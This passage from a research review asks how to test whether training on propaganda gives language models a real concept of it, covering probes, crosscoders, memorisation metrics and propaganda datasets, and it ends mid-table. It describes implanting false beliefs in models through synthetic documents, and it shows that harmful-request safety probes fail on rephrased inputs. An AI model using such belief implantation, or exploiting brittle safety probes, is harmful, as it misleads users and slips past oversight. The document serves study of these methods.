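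An untrained network provides another baseline. Its random parameters scramble the input but don't erase it, so a probe can often recover whatever the words alone reveal. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in three language models and in untrained copies of them. For Qwen 3.5-4B, the average score was 0.80 in the trained model and 0.61 in the untrained copy, where 0.5 is chance. Only the difference can be due to training. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes predicted how drug-like a molecule is almost as well from an untrained chemistry model (0.581) as from a trained one (0.586).

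### Vocabulary, phrasing and transfer

A probe that passes these checks may still depend on vocabulary. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in several models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same collections, but a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, usually exceeded 95% without using a language model. The probes' accuracy fell sharply on harmful requests from other collections. One probe of Llama 3.1 70B fell from 99.4% to 0.5%, so it labeled almost every harmful request harmless.

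The researchers then made the harmful requests harmless without changing their form, for example by turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of them as harmful, with accuracy between 8% and 37%. When the researchers paraphrased the same harmless requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the original phrasing had caused the errors. Single words also caused errors, and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process" as harmful.

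These results show that the probes missed the concept, but the models may still represent it. Phrasing separated the two groups almost perfectly in the training data, so the probes could score well by detecting phrasing alone. The same would happen with press releases full of phrases like "far-sighted leadership" and news reports without them. Comparing two models on the same articles doesn't solve the problem, because the model trained on press releases may encode the stock phrases more sharply, which would raise probe accuracy. This could explain the small gain in probe accuracy from 4chan posts.

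The remedy is to test probes on text where familiar wording doesn't reveal the answer. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) wrote 200 pairs of sentences in which the act stays the same and a mild word changes its moral status. In one pair, a woman lies to her parents either to protect her brother or to humiliate him. The pairs follow four patterns, which vary the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles. A word-count classifier still scored 63% on them, because the changed words themselves hint at the answer. The decisive test therefore trained a probe on three patterns and applied it to the fourth, which shares almost none of these clue words with the others. The probes transferred to the new pattern, a result that word recognition can't easily explain.

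In OLMo-2 1B, probes began to detect openly moral words such as "betrayed" after 1,000 training steps, but they didn't separate the subtler pairs until about step 5,000. A comparable test for official messaging would train a probe on releases about harvests and apply it to releases about wars, or train it on one government's releases and apply it to another's. Both the training and test sets would need to include independent reports on the same subjects. Results from a single collection can easily mislead, since some probes for truth work on affirmative sentences but fail on negated ones.

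Accuracy also stops being informative once it nears its maximum. The probe for openly moral words reached about 95% by step 4,000 and hardly changed over the remaining 32,000 steps that Reblitz-Richardson examined. To detect later changes, Reblitz-Richardson added increasing amounts of random noise to the activations until the probe's accuracy fell below 60%. A model that encodes a property by a wide margin, or in several places at once, should tolerate more noise.

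This test revealed a difference that did not show up in accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned copies of a model on moral stories, on bare statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on general text. Probe accuracy peaked at 74% to 75% in all three, but the copy trained on bare statements tolerated less noise on average (5.6, compared with 6.9 and 7.4 for the others). Repetitive moralising may therefore produce a more brittle encoding than natural text, which would fit the experiments on variety. The evidence is thin, because the test used only five levels of noise. The test can also mislead when activations differ in size. Activations are about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones, so the same noise disturbs the late layers less. Comparisons between layers therefore need noise scaled to the size of the activations, and comparisons between models probably do too.

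### Do more dimensions mean a richer representation?

Effective rank requires no labels, which makes it attractive when researchers don't know which new features to look for. To calculate it, Li, Agrawal and colleagues recorded a model's activations on many texts and found the perpendicular directions along which they vary. The singular values of the activations' covariance matrix give the variance along each direction. Dividing them by their sum gives shares pᵢ that add up to 1, and effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

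effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If the activations vary equally along four directions, each direction's share of the variance is 0.25, the entropy is ln 4 and the effective rank is 4. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is only 0.168 and the effective rank is about 1.2, although the activations still vary along four directions. Using shares of the standard deviation instead of the variance would raise the effective rank in the second case to 2.2.

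Such lopsided shares are common in practice. Language models produce a few extremely large values, called massive activations, often at the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction carries 97% of the variance in a middle layer of GPT-2, which has 768 activations per token. The effective rank would be 1.3 if the other 3% were spread evenly over 100 directions, and only 1.4 if it were spread evenly over all the remaining 767. The model could therefore gain hundreds of weak features with little change in effective rank. The last layer may be less affected. In Pythia-1.4B, the dominant direction carries over 90% of the variance in a middle layer but only 11% in the last.

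Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured effective rank at the last token in the last layer. After a short first phase in which the activations collapse onto a few directions and the models repeat themselves, effective rank grows and later contracts. To measure memorisation, the researchers compared the predictions of Pythia models with those of a lookup method that finds the longest match to the preceding words in the training text and predicts whatever followed it. About 72% of the matches were no more than four tokens long, so agreement with this method mostly indicates memorisation of common short word sequences.

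Agreement peaked near the end of the growth phase. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved during both growth and contraction, but on TriviaQA, where a model must produce the fact itself, most of the improvement came during contraction. Li, Agrawal and colleagues call these findings primarily correlational, so the results don't show that fewer dimensions cause better recall.

Their simplified mathematical model suggests why some gains might come during contraction. In it, common tokens become distinct from one another first, and rare tokens form their own clusters later, when the model has to reuse its dominant directions and effective rank is already falling. If official messaging is rare in the training text, a feature for it could emerge at that later stage.

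Effective rank also gives most weight to directions with high variance, which may not be the ones that matter. When the researchers kept only Pythia-1B's ten largest directions, its accuracy on the science questions fell from 84% to 23%, about the same as guessing. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 85%.

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, gives stronger evidence for counting dimensions, but only in image classifiers. Yadav uses the participation ratio, 1/Σpᵢ², which is related to effective rank and equals 4 and 1.06 for the two cases above. Among 52 image classifiers, those whose final activations used more dimensions tended to be more accurate (r = 0.75 after adjusting for model size). Among eight text models fine-tuned to recognise positive and negative reviews, those that used more dimensions strongly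 tended to be less accurate (r = −0.96). A model that only has to choose between two answers can apparently do this best with very few directions.

Yadav's experiments show that a large increase in effective dimension can consist entirely of noise. In one image classifier, noise raised the effective dimension from 10 to 229 and lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. In another, it raised the dimension by 666 and lowered accuracy by 76 points. Yadav argues from these results that the geometry itself affects accuracy, but noise also destroys information, so the experiments can't show that the extra dimensions caused the loss.

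Yadav studied 15 models that generate text, like those in the propaganda studies, but did not measure their accuracy. Yadav reports that the models' final dimension correlates with how much the dimension grew between the first layer and the last (r = 0.69), but that growth is itself calculated from the final dimension. An OPT model with 125 million parameters had the highest final dimension (40.7), and GPT-2 XL, which is more than ten times larger, had the lowest (4.2).

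The result also depends on which layer is measured. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) found in eight models that effective rank rises over roughly the first fifth of the layers, stays level through the middle and falls over the last fifth. Researchers therefore have to compare models at the same layer and on the same texts.

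An increase in the number of dimensions a model uses doesn't by itself show that its representations are richer. The increase may come from memorised phrases, noise or new concepts, and a single new concept may need only one direction among thousands. If effective rank rose after training on press releases but not after training on neutral reports, that would show that the two kinds of text had affected the model differently, but not what the model had learned from either.

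### Matching features across models

Sparse autoencoders can give a more specific answer because researchers can inspect the features in their dictionaries one at a time, but comparing dictionaries is difficult. Researchers can match features with similar directions if both dictionaries describe the same model, but not if they describe two separately trained models, where the same direction can mean different things.

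A crosscoder avoids the problem with its shared dictionary. It takes both models' activations on the same text, combines them into a single list of feature strengths **f**, and reconstructs each model's activations from that list:

activations of model A ≈ W_A **f** + b_A

activations of model B ≈ W_B **f** + b_B

Here b_A and b_B are constants, and each column of W_A or W_B is the direction of one feature in that model. Training penalises reconstruction error and the use of many features at once. If a feature's direction is long in one model and has almost zero length in the other, the feature belongs to the first model only. Researchers usually express this as the length in B divided by the sum of both lengths. A ratio of 0.5 means the feature is equally strong in both models, and 1 means it is found only in B. Suppose A was trained without press releases and B with them, and "official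 praise" has length 2 in A and 6 in B. The ratio is 6/8 = 0.75.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used this method to follow features through pretraining. For Pythia-1B, they compared versions saved after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, with a dictionary of 16,384 features for the middle layer. They were interested in the features that help a model make verbs agree with their subjects, so they estimated how much its preference for the correct verb would change if they set each feature to zero. They then divided each feature's total effect among the three versions:

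| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model relied more on features for particular word fragments early in training, and more on features for grammatical categories later. Its accuracy had levelled off by 4 billion tokens, so testing only its answers would not have revealed the later changes. In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, features for single languages were replaced by features shared between languages, though less so for Arabic and Hindi. A concept of official messaging might develop similarly, starting as a detector for the phrase "far-sighted leadership" and later responding to a government's boasts in any wording.

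The numbers in the table are shares, so 0.99 doesn't mean that a feature has a large effect. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions of features are partly subjective and that their effect estimates don't guarantee causation. They also compared versions from a single training run. Two separately pretrained models will differ in some features by chance, so a propaganda feature found in only one of them would prove little. Training another pair on identical text with different seeds would let researchers measure how many features differ by chance.

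### When the dictionary misleads

The dictionaries also vary by chance. Delisle and Tan trained several sparse autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations with different seeds, then ranked the features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

The cause was the direction that carries most of the variance. An autoencoder can reconstruct it with one feature that points in that direction, or with dozens that point partly in that direction and cancel out in all others. Each seed produces a different combination. Removing one of these features upsets the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, which makes the feature look important.

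The same direction can also make poor reconstruction look good. For Qwen2.5 7B, the dictionaries explained 99.96% of the variance overall but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction. A feature for official messaging could easily be in the part they miss.

Delisle and Tan fix this by subtracting the dominant direction before training the dictionary and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features with a match in another run rose from 4–40% to between 73% and almost 100%. In crosscoders for Pythia-1.4B, it rose from 3–4% to 83–93%. Researchers can also keep an existing dictionary and exclude from the ranking the features that partly align with the dominant direction, which make up at most 4% of the total. Neither method makes the rest of the dictionary much more stable. Across all features, only 44–68% had a match in another run.

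Crosscoders are also poor at detecting the effects of narrow training, such as continued pretraining on a few thousand press releases. Their training favours frequent features that both models share, because those contribute most to the reconstruction. A small change in a rarely active feature adds little to the reconstruction error, so the dictionary may never represent it. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that differ between the models, and also train it to reconstruct the difference between the models' activations. They run both models on text that each has written, which makes the effects of fine-tuning easier to detect.

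Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with known changes, including one that had learned a false fact about baking and one that had learned to give risky financial advice. It found a feature that influenced the new behaviour in all ten cases, whereas the best of the older crosscoders did so in six. Because a method designed to find differences might also report ones that don't exist, they applied it to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The length ratios of all the features reserved for differences stayed between 0.49 and 0.51, and none of the features had a systematic effect. This result is reassuring, but the test was not a hard one, since the copies had no differences at all. Comparing two copies trained on different neutral news articles would be a harder test.

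A feature that stands out after training isn't necessarily new. When Kassem and colleagues steered the original models with the features they had found, those models often showed the new behaviour too. They conclude that the feature for harmful advice was already present but normally inactive, which is consistent with the earlier evidence on insecure code. The baking example is harder to interpret. The original model's answers normally rejected the claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450 °F, but affirmed it under steering. The model may have had a dormant feature for this claim, or the steering itself may have introduced it. For official messaging, a better test would be to check whether the feature is already active when the original model processes press releases. If it is, the training probably amplified an existing concept.

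### Removing or adding the feature

Steering a model, or removing a feature from it, provides stronger evidence if researchers predict the result in advance. Suppose they have found a direction for official messaging. Removing it should make the model worse at judging whether a government wrote an unfamiliar article, but should leave its grammar and knowledge of farming intact. Adding it while the model reads an independent report should make the model more likely to attribute the report to a government.

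Delisle and Tan used a test of this kind for the choice between "is" and "are". They took five of the 50 features ranked as most important and copied their strengths from a sentence with a different subject into the original sentence, which should reverse the model's choice. As a control, they copied the strengths from a sentence in which only some other noun had changed, which should have no effect. With the standard dictionaries, GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5 7B never passed both parts of the test. With the repaired dictionaries, they passed 7%, 38% and 2% of the time, respectively. Gemma-2-2B, which is less affected by massive activations, passed about 65% of the time with either kind. Features can therefore recur reliably across seeds without controlling the behaviour that researchers expect them to control.

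If removing a feature doesn't change a model's behaviour, that doesn't prove the feature is irrelevant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains that networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so when researchers block one, another can take over. This redundancy also means that several incompatible explanations of a behaviour may each pass a causal test. The paper recommends more targeted interventions. For official messaging, researchers could remove several candidate features together, try adding them too, and do the same with random directions of equal size, as Nadaf did for harmful answers.

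Strong steering can damage a model's language, as it did in the 4chan experiment, so researchers should compare models when steering has reduced their general ability equally, rather than at the same steering strength. They can steer each model at many strengths, measure the loss on ordinary text each time, and compare the effects where the loss has risen by the same amount. But average loss may not reveal damage to a single subject, so a study of propaganda should include political questions unrelated to official messaging.

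The model trained without press releases needs the same test. It may already have a direction for official messaging, learned from history books and quotations. If removing that direction changes its behaviour as much as it changes the other model's, the press releases added nothing.

The table gives the result that would count as growth for each instrument, and the most likely way to get a similar result without it:

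| Instrument | Evidence for growth | Main false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Beats word counts, arbitrary labels and an untrained network, and works on new subjects and governments | The probe recognises stock phrases or outlets |
| Probe with added noise | Tolerates more noise relative to the size of the activations | The activations have become larger |
| Effective rank | None on its own | Memorised phrases or noise |
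| Sparse autoencoder | A feature that recurs across seeds and is active on unfamiliar official messaging | A feature that one seed produced, often because of massive activations |
| Crosscoder | A feature that is repeatedly stronger after training on press releases than after training on neutral text | A chance difference between training runs, or an old feature that training amplified |
| Removing or adding a feature | The predicted change in behaviour, larger than in the control model at equal loss | General damage to the model |

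## Which tests of behaviour separate understanding from memorisation and fluency?

Conceptual growth should also show in how a model behaves on new cases, but tests of this behaviour can give false positives too. A model may pass because it has seen the test text before, or because it responds to the vocabulary of press releases regardless of their content.

### Measuring memorisation

The simplest measure of memorisation is verbatim completion. Researchers give the model the opening of a training passage and count the passage as memorised if the model writes the rest word for word. Waight and colleagues used a looser version, in which commercial models completed state phrases.

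Verbatim completion overcounts, because a model can guess some endings without having seen the passage. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of "The murder was committed by", which a model may complete with "John Doe" because that name is a common placeholder. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an ending s after an opening p is

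P(s | p) = P(s) × P(p | s) / P(p)

so it can be high just because s is common everywhere. They therefore count a passage as memorised only if it meets two conditions:

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The researchers choose the thresholds m and n. To estimate P(s), they average the probability of the ending after many openings drawn at random from the training text. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that count as memorised under verbatim completion failed this stricter test.

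Drawing the random openings from other press releases would adapt the test to propaganda. Suppose a model ends one release with a slogan 60% of the time. If it ends other releases with the same slogan 20% of the time, the ratio is only 3, and the model has probably learned a stock phrase of the genre. If it does so only 0.01% of the time, the ratio is 6,000, and the model is recalling that release.

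Counterfactual memorisation measures how much a model's performance on a passage depends on having trained on it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it as

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

where accuracy is the share of tokens that a model predicts correctly. Training a separate model without each passage would be far too expensive. They instead trained 400 small models on random quarters of the same corpus, so that about 100 models had seen any given passage and about 300 had not. An announcement in capital letters scored 0.65, a news story about a suspended student scored 0.28, and an automated report on stock options scored 0.04.

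The stock report scored low because the corpus contained many near-copies of it, so leaving one out made little difference. The same would happen with a press release that forty newspapers print. If researchers remove one copy, the model still learns the same words from the other 39, and the low score could be mistaken for a sign that it memorised nothing. To measure the memorisation, they would have to remove every version at once. A passage can also score low because it was too hard to learn, since the models did poorly on some garbled texts even after training on them.

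The ratio that Tiwari and colleagues use needs no retraining, and it correlated fairly well with counterfactual memorisation (r = 0.71) on 50 passages from Wikipedia. As another control, *Memory Dial* (2026) trains matched models that memorise to different degrees but perform about equally on unseen examples. If the models that memorised more also did better on a propaganda test, the test would probably be rewarding recall.

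### Formulaic text is easier to memorise

How easily a model memorises a passage also depends on the passage's structure. Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, treats a text's tokens as points in a model's activation space and estimates how many dimensions their arrangement needs, which is the text's intrinsic dimension. Effective rank instead describes a model's activations across many texts. Legal boilerplate from a website had an intrinsic dimension of about 2, and a travel writer's description of a lake had one of about 9.

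Arnold compared these values with whether models with 0.1 to 6 billion parameters completed the passages verbatim. Among passages with fewer than ten copies in the training text, models of every size memorised low-dimensional ones more often. With 10 to 100 copies, this pattern weakened in large models and slightly reversed in small ones. Above 100 copies, it almost disappeared.

Official prose can be as formulaic as a website's terms of use, so a model may memorise a press release from only a few copies. But Arnold counted only exact copies, and newspapers often reword a release. The dimensions also come from BERT, not from the models that memorised the text.

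### How to implant a belief

A model can do much more with a claim than recite it and still not recognise it as propaganda. *Believe It or Not*, for example, gave models false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, and tested how deeply the models believed them.

Their main method was to train Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents. They first described a world in which the false fact was true, including the fact's background and consequences. Another language model planned types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, and generated ideas for each type. It then wrote and revised 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages, because a model trained on the synthetic documents alone tended to bring up the false fact when answering unrelated questions.

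They compared this with two methods that require fewer resources. In the first, they put a persuasive description of the false fact in the prompt, using the most effective of 20 versions. In the second, model editing, they directly changed the parameters that link a subject to a fact, for example to replace "350 °F" with "450 °F".

To test whether the belief carried over, the researchers gave the models tasks that depended on it indirectly, such as programming a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the belief by telling the models that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asking them to find errors in a text that agreed with the belief, and having another model argue against it for four turns.

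Finally, the researchers examined the activations. They used a standard probe, trained on general knowledge, to test whether the model represented the false fact as true. They used a stricter probe to look for any direction in the activations that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements. They trained this second probe on a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts, and always tested it on a fact left out of the probe's training.

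| Method | Use in related tasks | Under challenge | Inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Frequent | Belief often collapsed | Looked true to the standard probe but not to the stricter one |
| Model editing | Rare | Belief was weak | Little resemblance to real knowledge |
| Synthetic documents | Frequent | Belief usually survived | Looked true to the standard probe, and sometimes to the stricter one |

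The success of synthetic documents depended on how plausible the false fact was:

| Kind of false fact | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Survived | Missed every fact |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Survived | Missed three of five |
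| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly survived | Detected |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed | Detected |

The results for recent events are less impressive than they look, because many of those falsehoods were already plausible to the original model. The synthetic documents also used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do. The stricter probe may have picked up traces of that, so its detections don't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods.

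A single test can be misleading. The model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but called it an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that an implanted belief may be role-play or appear only in some contexts. In early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), models reliably stated an implanted belief when asked directly, but the belief often had no visible effect on other tasks.

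Adding more kinds of document while keeping the total at 40,000 hardly changed answers to direct questions but greatly increased the use of the false fact in related tasks. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that rewriting a text for other purposes mainly helps with inferences.

When models were trained only on English documents, the belief also appeared as often in their Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean output as in their English output. The slant from scripted Chinese news spread much less evenly across languages, and was strongest in those that share characters with Chinese. Perhaps scripted news affected models less deeply than these documents did, but the two studies used different models and measured different things.

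### Why belief is not recognition

Suppose a model has absorbed a ministry's claim of a record harvest so deeply that it lowers its estimate of grain imports, defends the claim in a debate and represents it as true. The claim has become part of the model's knowledge, but the model could do all this without knowing that a ministry is promoting the claim, or why.

Deeply believing a falsehood may even make it harder to recognise. Models trained on synthetic documents about a false fact usually failed to spot it when asked to criticise a text that contained it, unless it was obviously false. They also rated documents about that fact as more realistic than the original model did. Similarly, a model that believes in the record harvest has one less reason to suspect the press release.

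Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found similar signs in Qwen3-8B. They used a tool that translates activations into words and counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. These words appeared often when the original model processed a false fact. In a model trained to believe the fact, they appeared no more often than when that model recalled something true.

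The main experiment trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, each stated in a prompt before the document. The model learned to accept new false facts placed in the same position. It acted on 65% of them after training on 100 facts and on 86% after training on 10,000, compared with 9% for the original model. Under pressure, it abandoned these beliefs more easily than models trained on a single fact did.

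The single-fact models, however, lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as a mineral called "orrenite", while the model trained on many facts kept most of it. So training on one consistent false story can weaken a model's judgement about things outside it.

Still, a person can accept that the harvest was good and also notice that the ministry is using it to win an election. A test of belief therefore can't show whether a model has a concept of propaganda. That requires a separate test with questions about the text's purpose.

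### Unfamiliar sources and invented countries

A model with a concept of propaganda should recognise it in outlets, languages and causes that were absent from its training. Researchers need to hold out all three together, because a new newspaper from the same government will often print familiar slogans, and a translated campaign still promotes the same cause.

In *ProBel*, Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model to find propaganda in English and Arabic. When they fine-tuned it only on English, its average score on Arabic fell below its score before fine-tuning, although fine-tuning on Arabic improved its performance in English. The English-trained model had evidently learned something narrower than the general concept of propaganda.

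Researchers can test a model on an invented country so that it can't rely on facts and opinions from its training text. They could describe the country, its crop figures and its coming election, then show the model a press release and an independent report. The names and events shouldn't resemble those of a real country, or the model may apply what it learned about that country. Because the researchers write the scenario, they know which facts each text leaves out.

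The same scenario can test whether a model understands who benefits from a claim. "Grain reserves will run out by March" could help a ministry that wants money for imports, or an opposition party that blames the ministry for the shortage. If researchers change only the background, the model's answer should change too. A model that merely writes fluently about propaganda may answer "the government" both times. If researchers score the probabilities of several possible answers, they should compare the probability of the right answer with the combined probability of all the wrong ones. Comparing it with one wrong answer at a time exaggerated preferences in Krestnikov's experiments.

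Invented scenarios suit this better than real texts because the test's designer sets the writer's purpose, whereas people can disagree about the purpose of a real text. Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas*, labelled tweets about the war in Ukraine by intent, such as shifting blame. Agreement between annotators was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.59 for a scheme based on persuasion techniques. The researchers explain that several intentions were often plausible at once.

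A model's ability to recognise propaganda should also not depend on which cause the text supports. Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026) point out in *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* that readers may take propaganda for neutral fact when it matches their views. Researchers could test a model for a similar bias with pairs such as "Only a traitor would vote against the new coal mine" and "Only a traitor would vote against the new wind farm". If the model flags 90% of the sentences for one cause and 60% of the sentences for the other, a bias towards the second cause is probably affecting its classifications. For a model trained on one government's press releases, the most important comparison is between sentences supporting that government and sentences supporting its rivals.

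### Setting style against content

Surface fluency can survive all of these changes, because propaganda from many countries shares a style. To detect it, researchers have to vary style and content independently. Suppose the wheat harvest rose by 4% and the potato harvest fell by half:

| | Manipulative content (hides the potato failure) | Fair content (reports both crops) |
|---|---|---|
| Propagandistic style | "Thanks to far-sighted leadership, our heroic farmers have triumphed again, with 4% more wheat!" | "Our heroic farmers won 4% more wheat from the soil, but a cruel blight stole half the nation's potatoes!" |
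| Neutral style | "It was a good year for farming, with wheat production up 4%." | "Wheat production rose 4%, while potato production fell by half." |

The model receives the figures for both crops, then classifies each text as manipulative or not. It needs the figures because the neutral but manipulative sentence gives no sign that it omits the potatoes.

A model that relies only on style labels both sentences in the top row manipulative and both in the bottom row fair. It scores 100% when style matches content and 0% when it doesn't, so with equal numbers of all four kinds of sentence it scores 50% overall, no better than guessing.

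An ordinary test set hides a model's reliance on style, because manipulative texts usually sound manipulative. If style and content agree in 95% of the texts, a model that judges only by style scores 95%. A second model that ignores style and judges the content correctly 85% of the time scores only 85%, so the test ranks the wrong model first. On just the texts where style and content disagree, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 85%.

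Most real models will probably rely partly on style and partly on content. One that follows style for 30% of the texts and judges the rest correctly by content would score 98.5% on the ordinary test and 70% on the crossed texts. Researchers should report scores for each of the four kinds of text separately, because a model that calls everything manipulative also gets half of the crossed texts right.

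Stähelin and colleagues found this kind of error in four language models. Before fine-tuning, the models often classified neutral reports and critical comments about the war as propaganda when they contained words such as "Nazi", "genocide" or "terrorist". Fine-tuning on only 210 tweets greatly reduced these errors, and those that remained were mostly borderline cases, such as explicit accusations of genocide. This is encouraging, but the study didn't include the opposite case, manipulation in calm language.

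### What the existing datasets measure

The dataset with the highest scores, QProp, is probably the least informative. *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026) cites an F1 score of 97.76 out of 100 on this collection of about 51,000 news articles. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are propaganda with the share of all propaganda that a model flags. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) explains that QProp's articles came from websites that a media-monitoring service had rated as propaganda or not. Afroz and colleagues call such source-based labels highly noisy, and a model can score well on them by recognising the outlet.

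Later datasets mark the phrases that use particular techniques, such as name-calling or appeals to fear. The best known, the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, covers 18 techniques. According to *When Agents Persuade*, the best system in a 2020 competition on this task reached an F1 of only 0.62.

These labels avoid the problem with outlets but depend heavily on style. In the dataset by Kmainasi and colleagues, a sentence counts as propaganda if it uses at least one propaganda technique. The fair sentence about heroic farmers would probably count because of its loaded language, and the calm sentence that hides the potato failure would probably not. Afroz and colleagues labelled 1,266 Indian news articles with 20 techniques. Leaving out a relevant fact is not among them, and an omission gives annotators no phrase to mark. A model that uses only style could therefore do well on such a dataset.

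In *Propainsight*, Liu, Ai and colleagues (2024) try to go further by labelling the feelings an article arouses and the intention behind it. Their dataset includes only 79 articles written by people, all from the Propaganda Techniques Corpus. One annotator labelled each task, so there is no measure of agreement between annotators, and GPT-4 drafted the descriptions of feelings for the annotators to accept or rewrite.

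The other 1,090 articles are synthetic. GPT-3.5 summarised a real article and identified the main parties to the events. The researchers picked one party at random, set an intention from its point of view, and had GPT-4 rewrite the summary using randomly selected techniques. It is useful that each article has a known purpose, but the researchers labelled only the techniques they had told GPT-4 to insert, so a model loses points for correctly finding any others.

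A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama model identified techniques in the synthetic articles about war with an F1 of 0.61. On the human-written articles, it reached at most 0.27, even with synthetic articles added to its training. It may have learned how GPT-4 inserts techniques better than it learned how people use them. The scores for intention are hardly informative, since they only measure how similar two descriptions are in meaning, and every model, trained or not, scored between 0.84 and 0.88.

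### How recent models score

Kmainasi and colleagues provide the most recent comparison. The table shows macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for propaganda and other text, for deciding whether a text is propaganda:

| System | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Always the more common label | 0.380 | 0.419 |
| Random guessing | 0.499 | 0.470 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.672 | 0.437 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.439 | 0.683 |
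| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| GPT-5 | 0.646 | 0.657 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 0.763 | 0.735 |

The fine-tuned model, with seven billion parameters, learned from tens of thousands of examples what these particular annotators call propaganda, while GPT-5 had only the instructions and definitions. The annotators' agreement with one another on which phrases to mark was only about 0.54, where 1 is perfect. The comparison therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 understands propaganda less well than the fine-tuned model.

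Results from the two small untrained models also suggest that the scores depend on how readily a model labels a text as propaganda. Llama does well in Arabic, where 64% of the texts count as propaganda, and worse than random guessing in English, where 28% do. Qwen shows the opposite pattern. If Llama applies the label more often than Qwen, this would explain much of the difference. AUC avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the threshold for applying the label.

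Success on one dataset doesn't guarantee success on another, even in the same language. When Kmainasi and colleagues added more English articles to the training data, the score of a model trained only to separate propaganda from other text rose from 0.582 to 0.711 on the new test set but fell from 0.641 to 0.593 on the older English one. Training on several related tasks and both languages raised both scores.

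Marking the exact phrases remains much harder. Afroz and colleagues scored models by how much their marked phrases overlapped with the annotators', with 1 as a perfect score. A fine-tuned Mistral model with 24 billion parameters scored 0.41 on the Indian articles and 0.24 on the Propaganda Techniques Corpus. GPT-4o-mini, given no examples, scored 0.29 and 0.17. Two annotators agreed with each other at 0.63 on a similar measure, although the 20 articles they were compared on included deliberately ambiguous ones.

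Some of these scores may be too high because the models saw the test data in training, a problem called contamination. The Propaganda Techniques Corpus has circulated since 2019, and a 2024 competition reused it for its English texts. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a check in which researchers hide one answer option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to restore it. On MMLU, leading commercial models restored the option far more often than expected by chance.

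Researchers could check a propaganda dataset in the same way, by hiding its labels or the second half of an article and asking the model to fill them in. A failure wouldn't prove that the model hadn't seen the data, since it may have learned from a passage that it can't recite. Newly written texts about invented countries are safer if the researchers keep them offline until testing ends.

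## What experiment would settle whether propaganda enriches a model?

The missing experiment would train otherwise identical models, some on propaganda and others on suitable control texts, then test which represent the concept of propaganda more clearly. The design below is an original proposal, not a published study, and its numbers should be revised after a pilot. Like the 4chan experiment, it uses models of about one billion parameters, but it adds the control texts that experiment lacked.

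### Six kinds of added text

All the models would share 20 billion tokens of ordinary web text. Each would also receive 0.4 billion tokens of added text, about 2% of the total, and only this part would differ between the six arms (groups of models that get the same treatment). The examples suppose again that the wheat harvest rose by 4% and the potato harvest fell by half:

| Arm | Added text | Example |
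|---|---|---|
| Web text | More ordinary web pages | A film review |
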